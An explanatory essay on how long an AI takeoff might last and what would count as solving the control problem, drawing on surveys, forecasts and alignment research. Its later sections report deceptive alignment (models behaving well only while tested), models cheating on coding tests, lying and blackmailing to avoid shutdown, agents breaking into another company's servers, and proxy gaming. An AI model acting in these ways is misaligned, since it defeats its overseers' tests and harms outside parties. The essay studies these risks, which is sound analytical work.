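Software experiments can be quick, but many others can't. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse, and a new alloy has to go through years of stress before anyone knows how it ages. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence can reduce the number of tests but not the time each one takes.

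Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, supports this with a simulated agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. The more intelligent the agent, the more often it picks the most promising hypothesis instead of a random one. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is good. An agent that picks the best one 90 percent of the time, and guesses otherwise, will succeed in 91 percent of its tests, compared with 19 percent for an agent that picks the best one only 10 percent of the time. The first agent therefore makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. Even if good hypotheses were extremely rare, it could not be more than 9 times as fast (90 ÷ 10).

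The value of this advantage depends on how long each test takes. In one of Luuk's comparisons, an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital field and 902 in a physical field, where each test took 100 times as long.

The limit of nine depends on how Luuk represents intelligence, with both agents choosing from the same pool of hypotheses. A much better scientist might think of a hypothesis outside the pool, design a single experiment that settled twenty questions, or run thousands of tests in parallel. This could greatly reduce how many two-year drug trials had to be run one after another, though each would still take two years.

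Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect delays in the first two steps in *AI 2027*, which involve programming and choosing experiments on computers. It matters more for the last step, where AI has to surpass the best professionals at everything, including chemistry and medicine, and most for whatever a superintelligence tries to do afterwards. Davidson made a similar allowance in 2023. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up research on chips about 100 times, but raise the output of the whole economy only about sixfold.

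New medicines and materials could therefore lag well behind the software. Luuk's simulations suggest that people could also make use of delays. When he made the agents in the digital field wait for permission at certain points, the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent had been wasting hardly any time, so most of the time it now lost was spent waiting.

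### What AI research looked like in 2026

Kwa estimates that in January 2026 AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in AI research. By the strict formula, that would make research 1.33 to 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. He couldn't check his model against earlier years because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was "leading" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, and people still supervised the work. There has been no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Cunningham and co-authors concluded the same month that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out that AI's scores on real research tasks at OpenAI had stayed flat.

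This evidence rules out a loop that is already running away. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of a later takeoff, because the models don't predict a dramatic effect at this stage. Even if "leading" a task meant doing it with no human help, automating 26 percent of research would speed it up by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. A twofold speed-up would require automating half the tasks, and a tenfold one would require 90 percent. An outsider could easily miss a gain of a third, since the pace of AI progress also varies with how many chips companies buy and how many people they hire.

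The share of research that AI automates is therefore worth tracking closely, and only the AI companies can measure it well. Sarma and colleagues want them to develop a standard way to measure it, and want independent researchers to test takeoff models against what happens, as climate scientists do with theirs. They suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. If Claude's share rose by as much again in the six months after August 2026, it would pass half in February 2027. If "leading" means something close to automating, research at Anthropic should then be going about twice as fast as it would without AI. If it wasn't, that would be evidence that chips or the remaining human tasks were holding it back more than these models assume.

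## What do surveys and forecasters say about its length?

Most people who model the takeoff estimate that it will likely last a few years or less. AI researchers tend to expect a longer wait when surveyed. In three surveys between 2012 and 2022, the median respondent gave superintelligence only a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI. Metaculus forecasters are closer to the modelers, but their median estimate rose from 6 months in 2022 to 42 months in 2024, then fell to 33 months in 2025.

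### Asking AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to take a survey for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave AI a 10 percent chance of going from matching a typical human in most professions to greatly surpassing every human in those professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

The 75 percent depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups, and 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. That group's median estimates were 15 percent within two years and 90 percent within thirty. The 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors gave medians of 5 and 50 percent. Members of the Greek AI association gave 5 and 55 percent, and participants in a conference on the philosophy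 and theory of AI gave 10 and 60 percent. The thirty-year medians of these last two groups were much closer to that of the most-cited authors than to that of the Oxford group. The average of the four thirty-year medians is about 64 percent.

At least one prominent critic of AI research, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part, telling Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show what the rest believed. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" and that nobody should take the results as well-founded predictions.

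AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences a similar question, with stricter definitions of the start and end. The period starts when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and ends when machine intelligence is "vastly better than humans at all professions". The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found median estimates of a 10 percent chance that this would happen within two years and a 50 percent chance within thirty. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which drew 738 responses, found 10 and 60 percent for the same periods.

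AI Impacts told respondents that "vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI that did every job slightly better than the best person, at a thousandth of the cost, would count. Respondents who answered with that in mind were forecasting something easier to achieve than superintelligence, so researchers may expect superintelligence to take longer than these figures suggest.

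In both years AI Impacts also asked how likely machine intelligence was to make technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median answers were 20 percent within two years of human-level AI and 80 percent within thirty. So respondents thought a huge speed-up in technology was more likely than AI vastly better than people at everything. Those views are reasonable together, because a hundred million AI scientists no cleverer than human ones could still do a great deal of research.

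In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked each of them only one of three related questions about an intelligence explosion. That kept the survey short, but it means nobody can check whether the researchers who found the argument for an explosion convincing also expected a short gap.

### How much the wording matters

Small changes in a question can shift researchers' answers by decades. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2042 and an even chance that machines could do every occupation by 2098. The second date is 56 years after the first, though it should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job.

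Researchers also give later dates when asked for the probability of an event within a given number of years than when asked how many years it will take to reach a given probability. In 2016, people asked when human-level AI would be 50 percent likely gave a median of 40 years. People asked for the probability within 40 years said 30 percent, though a consistent group would have said 50. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a 2019 survey, where people asked for a number of years gave timelines 57 percent shorter than people asked for a probability.

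The surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by AI Impacts both asked how likely the takeoff was to happen within two years and within thirty. Asking for the chance of an event within a fixed number of years produces later dates than asking for a date directly. If the same bias applies to intervals, the researchers surveyed would have given a shorter takeoff had they been asked how long it would last.

Wording doesn't always make this much difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about human extinction got similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5 or 10 percent. But AI Impacts asked about the interval in the same words in 2016 and 2022, so the agreement between those years doesn't show that a different wording would get similar answers.

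### From six months to forty-two

The Metaculus user casens posted a question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence at the end of 2021. *AI safety and timelines*, a Metaculus contest essay, gives the April 2022 forecast. The later rows come from the question page.

| Date | A quarter of the probability is below | Median | A quarter is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 7 weeks | 6 months | 27 months |
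| November 2024 | 12 months | 42 months | 142 months |
| July 2025 | 8 months | 30 months | 120 months |

By October 2025 the median on casens' question had risen slightly, to 33 months, with 332 people forecasting.

The change was smaller than the medians suggest. Forecasters in both 2022 and 2025 would have considered a gap of 8 to 27 months quite ordinary. In July 2025 they also gave a 12 percent chance of a gap longer than 50 years.

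Forecasters expected superintelligence sooner in November 2024 than in April 2022, even though the gap had grown. In April 2022 their median date for weak AGI, the start point, was 2037, which puts superintelligence in 2037 or 2038. In November 2024 they expected weak AGI in October 2027, and adding 42 months gives April 2031 for superintelligence. (Adding medians like this is only a rough guide.) The gap grew because weak AGI moved about ten years closer and superintelligence only six or seven.

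The expected takeoff can lengthen even while AI advances quickly. Suppose a new model does surprisingly well on exams and conversation but no better than expected at inventing things. Forecasters would bring forward their date for weak AGI, which depends on exams and conversation, by more than their date for superintelligence.

The 2022 essay suggests another reason. If AGI arrived in 2037, the world might have far more computing power than the first AGI needed (a "hardware overhang"), so its owners could speed it up or run huge numbers of copies almost at once. An AGI that arrived in 2027 would have fewer spare chips to expand into. On this account, starting earlier really would make the takeoff slower.

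Some of the movement is probably noise. Barnett's question about a superintelligent oracle has the same start point as casens' question about superintelligent AI. The median for the oracle question rose from 20 months in December 2024 to 22 in October 2025, while the median for superintelligent AI fell from 42 months to 33 over roughly the same period. If forecasters had changed their minds about what weak AGI would be like, both medians should have moved the same way. Only 231 people had forecast on the oracle question by December 2024, so a few dozen newcomers could have shifted its median.

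### Has AGI become an easier target?

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra notes that even many people who aren't very worried about AI now expect AGI within ten years or think it already exists. Her point about milder definitions of AGI could explain long gaps between AGI and superhuman AI without any change in the technology, since an easier definition makes only the AGI date earlier.

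The effect could easily be big enough. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected almost six years between weak AGI and the site's stricter general AI, which is about twice the 33-month gap.

The Metaculus definition was already an easy one in 2022. The essay describes the start point as a single system that meets four criteria, as it still was in 2025, so the gap didn't lengthen because of a switch to a milder definition. Forecasters may have changed their minds about what the tests prove. According to the essay, passing a searching Turing test would take human-level ability in several complex areas. By 2024, forecasters had seen language models that talked fluently and did well in exams but couldn't replace most office workers, so a system that passed all four tests must have seemed further from superintelligence than it had two years earlier. The title may have encouraged this, since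 the essay called the start point "AGI" and the later title calls it "(weak) AGI".

The researcher surveys are a poor test of Cotra's idea. Müller and Bostrom's start point is easier to reach than AI Impacts', so if she is right, their respondents should have expected a longer gap. Their most-cited authors, the group most like AI Impacts' respondents, gave a 5 percent chance that the gap would last two years or less, compared with 10 percent in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. This fits her idea, but both groups gave the same 50 percent chance that it would last thirty years or less. Müller and Bostrom's end point is also easier to reach, which should shorten the gap, and only 29 of the most-cited authors replied.

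A more recent poll of 103 researchers, conducted by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed, while only 6 percent thought superintelligence did. At least 16 percent must therefore believe that the takeoff has started but not finished. Their estimates of its length will be longer than those of someone who counts from when AI can do every job, even if they agree about the date of superintelligence.

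To test the idea properly, someone would have to ask the same people when they expect superintelligence and when they expect several kinds of AGI. Until then, the idea is a good reason not to read a long gap between AGI and superintelligence as a forecast of slow progress.

### Alexander's ranges

Alexander's forecasts from June 2026 avoid some of this confusion because they all start from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. On Astral Codex Ten he gives three figures for each interval:

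| Time from AGI to | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

His case for the four years is that AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. Chess took longer, with about 16 years between professional level and the champion's. Alexander accepts that progress could slow above the human level, because AI would have less to learn from.

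The range in the second row is so wide that it's hard to plan around. He thinks a gap of under two years is as likely as one of more than fifty. If a government used his median of ten years as its deadline, it would have a substantial chance of being far too late and an equal chance of being decades early.

He calls his figure for the point of no return a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of his other estimates, so it deserves less weight than the other two. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the century-a-year AI in the late 2030s, with the point of no return around then or in the early 2040s.

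### Why the groups disagree

The forecasts are easier to compare as chances within two and thirty years. The ranges below follow from the quartiles.

| Who and when | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| Metaculus, April 2022 | 50–75% | over 75% |
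| Metaculus, July 2025 | 25–50% | 75–88% |
| Alexander, AI smarter than geniuses, 2026 | 25–50% | over 75% |
| Alexander, century-a-year AI, 2026 | 25% | 50–75% |

The estimates of the chance of a short takeoff differ mostly because different groups answered different questions. AI progress doesn't explain the gap, because the higher estimate came first. Metaculus forecasters put the chance above 50 percent a few months before the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put it at 10 percent, in the summer of 2022. The 2022 essay describes the Metaculus interval as ending when an AI can do any task at least as well as the best human of 2021. That is a good deal easier than the AI Impacts standard of being vastly better than people at all professions.

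People also choose which questions to answer, so those who predict superintelligence on a forecasting site probably take the idea more seriously than the average author of a conference paper. AI Impacts, on the other hand, probably surveys too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it uses to find respondents. Leaving company researchers out would lower a survey's figure for a fast takeoff, because they seem more inclined to expect it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The company researchers may know more about what their systems can do, or they may just be surrounded by people who believe in those systems. Sarma and colleagues warn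 that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which could raise the figure for a fast takeoff.

The forecasts also aren't independent of the models. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines and can't fully follow one of the arguments about whether a shortage of chips would slow progress. His agreement with its researchers therefore adds little to their case. Metaculus forecasters can consult the same models before making a forecast.

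These answers are good evidence of what informed people believe and how little they agree, but weak evidence of how long the takeoff will last. None of the respondents has seen a takeoff, and knowing how to train a model doesn't tell anyone how much research lies between an AI that can do every job and one far beyond every human. Still, the low figures are useful for planning, because even a 5 percent chance of disaster is enough to justify precautions. Even the most-cited authors surveyed in 2013, who were among the most doubtful respondents, gave a 5 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI.

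Forecasts that people can check sooner might show whose judgement to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, say 2028, and the public says 2037. By 2030 it should be clear which group was closest, though that would show only that the group can predict AI progress on software tasks.

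## What would count as solving the control problem?

In both invented histories, people solve the control problem in 2050. That could mean that most experts accepted a theory of safe AI, or only that a company announced it had one. These events could be decades apart, so a forecast of when the control problem will be solved needs a definite end point, as does a forecast of the time from human-level to superhuman AI.

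### Control and alignment

Writers use Bostrom's term "control problem" in two senses, which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates. The narrow problem is how people can stay in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem is how to make sure the system turns out well for people. An AI that obeyed every order would solve the narrow problem, but it could still harm its owners by giving them exactly what they asked for, as King Midas was harmed by his wish for gold. The wide problem could be solved without the narrow one if an AI ran the world kindly but nobody could switch it off.

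Passing a law would not solve the control problem in either sense. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee each attempt to limit it, or manipulate the people who enforce the law.

A claim to have solved alignment may also cover only part of the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes between telling a system the right thing to do and getting it to try to do that thing. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting lists, and the AI does so by making appointments harder to request. The hospital chose the wrong goal. But if training has taught the AI to please inspectors instead, rewording the goal won't help, because the AI isn't trying to achieve it.

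### Solving the problem or avoiding it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two things people want: safety and access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases. He uses "safety" to mean that "rogue" AI systems don't end up as the dominant actors on the planet. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown. But pursuing the benefits can make people less safe.

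He counts any loss of control to rogue AI as failure. If people stay safe, the outcome depends on whether they have built superintelligent agents, meaning systems that make plans and carry them out:

| Outcome | Have people built superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | no | there are none to use |
| Handling the problem | yes | no |
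| Solving the problem | yes | yes, and they have access to the main benefits |

A government that kept a superintelligence in a sealed building and used it only for mathematics would be handling the control problem. People today are avoiding the problem, because nobody has built a superintelligence. They might still get most of the benefits of one from narrower AI systems, though more slowly or at a higher cost.

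Avoiding the control problem gives people more time to solve it. If a treaty banned superintelligence in 2034 and collapsed in 2060, researchers would have gained 26 years. But if they hadn't used that time well, the danger in 2060 would be much the same as in 2034.

Carlsmith sets a lower bar for a solution than many people would. In his view, a solution doesn't have to work on the most powerful AI possible, last forever, or give AI exactly the values people would hold after unlimited reflection. In an earlier version of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he suggested that an AI that answered questions honestly would probably be enough, as long as people could use its answers to decide what other AI systems are allowed to do. He sets the bar there because a safe superintelligence could help with whatever remained. If it couldn't find a way to make its successors safe even with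 its best effort, people wouldn't have found one either.

On this definition, a company could also solve the problem too late, when a rogue AI was already loose or careless competitors held most of the power. Solving it wouldn't prevent every way of losing power to AI, either. Carlsmith's definition excludes power that people willingly hand over to systems that never go rogue, so much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even after the problem was solved in his sense.

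Carlsmith's definition also makes the two timelines difficult to compare. Solving the problem in his sense includes building superintelligent agents, so it can't happen before superintelligence arrives. People deciding whether to build such agents need a criterion they can check beforehand.

### What people could check beforehand

One candidate for a solution is a theory that experts accept. Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025) asks how many of them will consider the alignment techniques of the time sufficient. Someone would still have to decide what percentage is enough. Even if 70 percent were satisfied, the other 30 percent might have noticed a fatal flaw.

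*Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, asks whether at least 90 percent of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further AI development safe. The question's author intends to settle it mainly by asking three leading AI systems. This method is easy, but the answers would be worthless if those systems were trying to mislead people.

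A good record is easier to observe than agreement among experts. If a system has completed n tasks without a serious failure, and future tasks resemble past ones, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about:

3 ÷ n

If an AI has done three million tasks without a serious failure, its rate of serious failure is probably below one in a million. At 100 million tasks a day, it could still fail seriously 100 times a day. This estimate also doesn't cover new kinds of task, such as running a power grid when the AI has spent years answering customers' letters.

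Commercial success is even weaker evidence that the control problem is solved. Christiano, quoted in *AI Risk Intro 2*, expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. People usually fix technical problems by seeing what fails, but with alignment they may not see the important failure until it is too late to fix.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear plant operators have to write them. For an AI, the main claim might be that a model can't cause a catastrophe while it works in one company's data centre. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the skills to do serious harm, or that staff would stop it in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, and a critic could challenge any of them separately.

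A safety case covers a particular system and use, so a regulator can tell when it no longer applies. If the company connects the model to the public internet, it has to write a new one. But this also means that a valid safety case shows only that the control problem has been solved for that system and use, and even many valid cases would not show that the next model was safe.

A developer could also announce that it has solved the problem. An announcement would be the easiest event to assign a date to, and Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align a superintelligence* has unusually careful rules for what counts. OpenAI must claim, with at least 95 percent confidence, that the techniques it already has would produce a safe superintelligence. Calling them a good enough bet to try doesn't count, and neither does a claim that other senior leaders dispute. OpenAI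 may rely on a plan in which each generation of AI researchers aligns a slightly smarter one, if all its leaders are confident the plan will work.

These rules can determine whether OpenAI has made the claim, but the claim could still be false. A company that wants to sell a system, or to persuade regulators to let it build one, has a reason to believe that the system is safe. Even if the 95 percent figure were accurate, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that the superintelligence was unsafe.

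It is probably most useful to count the control problem as solved when outside experts have tested a control method on systems of a stated capability and there is a safety case for each important use. People could check whether this standard had been met before they built anything stronger, but meeting it would solve the problem only for systems up to the stated capability.

### Solved before what?

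The best-known forecasting question on the subject is Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* Its deadline is the arrival of weak AGI, which the site defines as a system that passes four tests.

The 2022 contest essay on Metaculus explains that, for this question, a solution could be alignment or another approach, such as limiting the actions an AI can take. The question resolves positively only if people consider the problem solved before the first AGI appears, so the answer depends on judgement as well as on the technology. A solution that comes after AGI but before superintelligence would not count.

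A "no" could therefore mean that people never solved the problem, or that they solved it after weak AGI but before superintelligence. This hardly mattered in 2022, when forecasters expected superintelligence within months of weak AGI. But the October 2025 forecasts put weak AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2030. On that timeline, a solution in 2029 would come a year before superintelligence, and the question would still resolve "no".

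So forecasters' estimate of about a 1 percent chance of a "yes" doesn't mean they give people only a 1 percent chance of solving the problem in time. A question that ended at superintelligence would come closer to measuring that. It would also have to leave time to put the solution into practice, since a new method can't protect anyone from a system that a careless company switches on before applying it.

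### Why "solved" needs a capability level

A method that controls today's systems may fail on stronger ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* allows for this by defining alignment as getting AI systems to do what people want and to keep doing so as they become more capable.

Checking an AI's work gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. The designers of Deep Blue knew it would try to win at chess, but they couldn't predict its moves, because that would have required them to play as well as it did. They could still see who had won. If an AI designs a new financial system for a country, its supervisors may not understand the design or the early signs that it is failing.

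*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger systems. It also cites a formal result that a sufficiently capable system can exploit the difference between what people actually want and the proxy used to measure it. For example, if a school rewards an AI tutor for exam marks, a weak tutor may respond by teaching better, while a stronger one may find a way to raise marks without teaching anything.

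A solution that works at one level of AI capability is worth more the longer AI stays at that level. *AI 2027* forecasts about four months between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher. If human researchers had a method that worked on the coder but not on the AI researcher, they would have about that long to extend it. In the thirty-year history, they might have years.

### When good behaviour is weak evidence

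An advanced AI is harder to test than a bridge because it might behave differently when engineers are watching. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned during evaluation but pursues different goals in real use.

If a model can recognise a test, repeating the same kind of test adds little evidence that the model is aligned. An aligned model and a deceptive one could both pass every test. To tell them apart, people would need to know why the models behaved well, and they can't yet find that out reliably. Methods for looking inside a model can identify individual features, but they don't explain its decisions. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), designers also can't reliably detect when and why even rudimentary AI systems will pursue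 certain subgoals.

People may not know when the control problem was solved until long afterwards. If researchers found a sound method in 2040 and spent ten years confirming it, a historian could date the solution to 2040 or 2050. A government deciding in 2041 whether to permit a superintelligence would have only an unconfirmed method to rely on.

### A task with no finishing date

Computer security is never finished, because attackers keep finding new weaknesses after engineers fix the old ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment is similar. It criticises the idea of pausing AI development until alignment is solved, because this treats alignment as something people can finish. It also calls for political and institutional measures alongside technical ones, because a system's behaviour depends on the society around it, which keeps changing.

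The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people can maintain control over AI "forever". *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) calls permanent control untenable and quotes Ward's reply to Russell that unjust repression often leads to revolution. Carlsmith worries that if AI systems can be wronged, controlling them may be unjust even when it works. He also thinks people who demand permanent safety are trying to control the future too tightly.

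If control is an ongoing task, no single date will mark its solution. People could instead ask whether they have a working method for each level of AI before anyone builds a system at that level. They might have one for human-level AI in 2034, lack one for a new kind of system that appears in 2037, and find it in 2039. The comparison with computer security understates one risk, though, because a company that loses its data to hackers can restore a backup and learn from the mistake, but people who have lost control to AI may not get another try.

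### Could full control be impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that people can never fully control a superintelligence, because they can't reliably predict, explain or verify what it will do. If he is right, no takeoff would be long enough for people to achieve full control.

A mathematical result supports part of this view. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. It works as follows:

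1. Computer scientists have long known that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They call this the halting problem.
2. Imagine an AI that runs whatever program it receives, and starts hurting people if that program stops.
3. A procedure that could always tell whether this AI was safe could also tell whether any program stops.
4. Since that is impossible, no such safety procedure exists.

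The proof rules out a checker that works on every possible AI, but not one that works on the systems people choose to build. By the same reasoning, no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. Sevilla and Burden (2021) point out that the result doesn't apply to AI whose harmful behaviour can't depend on running arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but reply that advanced AI will probably be able to run any program, and that developers have to show otherwise.

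They also offer their own argument, which they call less rigorous. An intelligent system can't know for certain what it will decide before it has thought it through. If a simple procedure could predict whether its decisions would be safe, the system could run the procedure on itself and learn the answer early, so no such procedure can exist.

The argument depends on the checker being simpler than the AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, although the calculation would take far more work than the choice. A slow checker that needs a lot of computation might therefore succeed where a simple one can't. The argument is also about certainty, which people don't demand of surgeons or aircraft. A safety case only has to show that the remaining risk is small enough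 to accept.

The most hopeful reply to Yampolskiy is that partial control might be enough if people extend it one level at a time, using AI systems they already trust to help check slightly stronger ones and stopping if the trusted systems can't find a safe way forward. People then wouldn't have to understand a superintelligence unaided, but errors can build up. If each of ten generations has a 99 percent chance of being safe, given that the one before it was, the chance that all ten are safe is about 90 percent. At 95 percent per generation, it falls to about 60 percent. The plan therefore needs very reliable checks at each level, or a way to recover when one fails.

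### Where things stand

As of October 2026, nobody had solved the control problem by any of these standards. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges.

AI systems well short of superintelligence already get around alignment requirements, according to *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. Suppose a developer cancels the release of a new model because it repeatedly exceeded its instructions in tests. The tests would have worked, and the failure would be stronger evidence than a pass. A model that passes may be safe or may only be behaving well because it is being tested, but one that breaks its limits while its developers are watching clearly isn't under reliable control.

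## How long might a solution take, and would it come in time?

Estimates of the time needed to solve the control problem range from a few years to several decades. Most are imprecise, because the people who give them rarely say what they would count as a solution. The best-known figure, four years, was a company's goal for its own research team.

### Four years or several decades

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence by July 2027. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. A footnote added that a solution would have to include enough evidence to convince other researchers.

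Sutskever and Leike were optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were becoming more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. None of these is a reason to expect a solution in four years rather than ten. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so nobody found out whether the goal was realistic.

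In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave OpenAI a 1 percent chance of meeting the deadline. This low figure probably reflects the end of the team more than the difficulty of the problem.

According to the Metaculus contest essay, forecasters in April 2022 gave a 10 percent chance of a solution before weak AGI. By December 2024 the Metaculus median was 1 percent. But over the same period, the expected arrival of weak AGI went from 15 years away to less than three. If the chance of finding a solution is the same every year, 10 percent over 15 years is about 0.7 percent a year, or 2 percent over three years. Most of the fall could therefore come from the earlier date for weak AGI rather than from less confidence in the research.

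Some researchers have become more hopeful. Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, explained why in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early in 2025 he was nervous because models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on coding tests and lying, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Over the next six months or so, new models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Simple additions to the training data almost eliminated behaviour such as blackmail in Anthropic's models.

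Leike gives no date for a solution. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Many current methods depend on that, and he considers alignment unsolved for models whose output people can't understand.

Others are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

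Events in the summer of 2026 were less encouraging. Leike's audits had rated an OpenAI model about as well aligned as Anthropic's best, but in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test. The agents weren't running on the model he had audited, so the break-in doesn't show that the audits were wrong, but it does show how quickly a good result can go out of date. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would seriously misbehave from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026).

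Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects a solution to take much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) rejects the idea that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower AI development. Alexander's most likely scenario takes more than a decade. In it, AI matches the best human alignment researchers in the early 2030s, and in the late 2030s people trust superintelligent systems to finish the work.

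### Work that more people can't speed up

Researchers who expect the problem to take decades often think that much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose a solution needs 3,000 person-years of experiments that can run in parallel, and four new theoretical ideas, each of which takes five years to develop and builds on the one before. A field of 300 people would finish the experiments in ten years and a field of 3,000 in one, but either would need 20 years to develop the four ideas.

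If the theory takes 20 years to develop, ten times as many researchers won't make up for the time lost by speeding up AI. This weakens the case some people make for speeding it up, which is that more researchers will take safety seriously once powerful systems exist.

People disagree about how much of alignment research is like this. Thousands of people could study the behaviour of current models at the same time, and engineers have often made rapid progress in wartime by dividing up the work. Developing new concepts is harder to speed up. In mathematics and physics, a generation of students has sometimes had to grow up with a flawed theory before one of them saw how to replace it. Alignment researchers also tend to start new lines of work instead of joining existing ones, so quadrupling their number wouldn't necessarily finish any one line in a quarter of the time.

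The boundary between the two kinds of work can shift. A 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the effort available or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. One such means is software that lets many AI agents work on a single project. An accurate simulation of how a model changes in training would be another, because researchers could try a hundred changes at once instead of waiting for each result.

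The time needed also depends on whether researchers can learn enough from today's models. If the important failures appear only in systems smarter than people, part of the work can't begin until those systems exist, and researchers will have to finish it before the systems become too powerful. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post by an alignment researcher, argues that the field needs many rounds of experiments on honesty, on following instructions and on systems made up of vast numbers of agents, rather than one clever idea. Researchers can run some of those rounds now, but the final ones will have to wait until the most advanced systems exist.

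### Could AI do the work?

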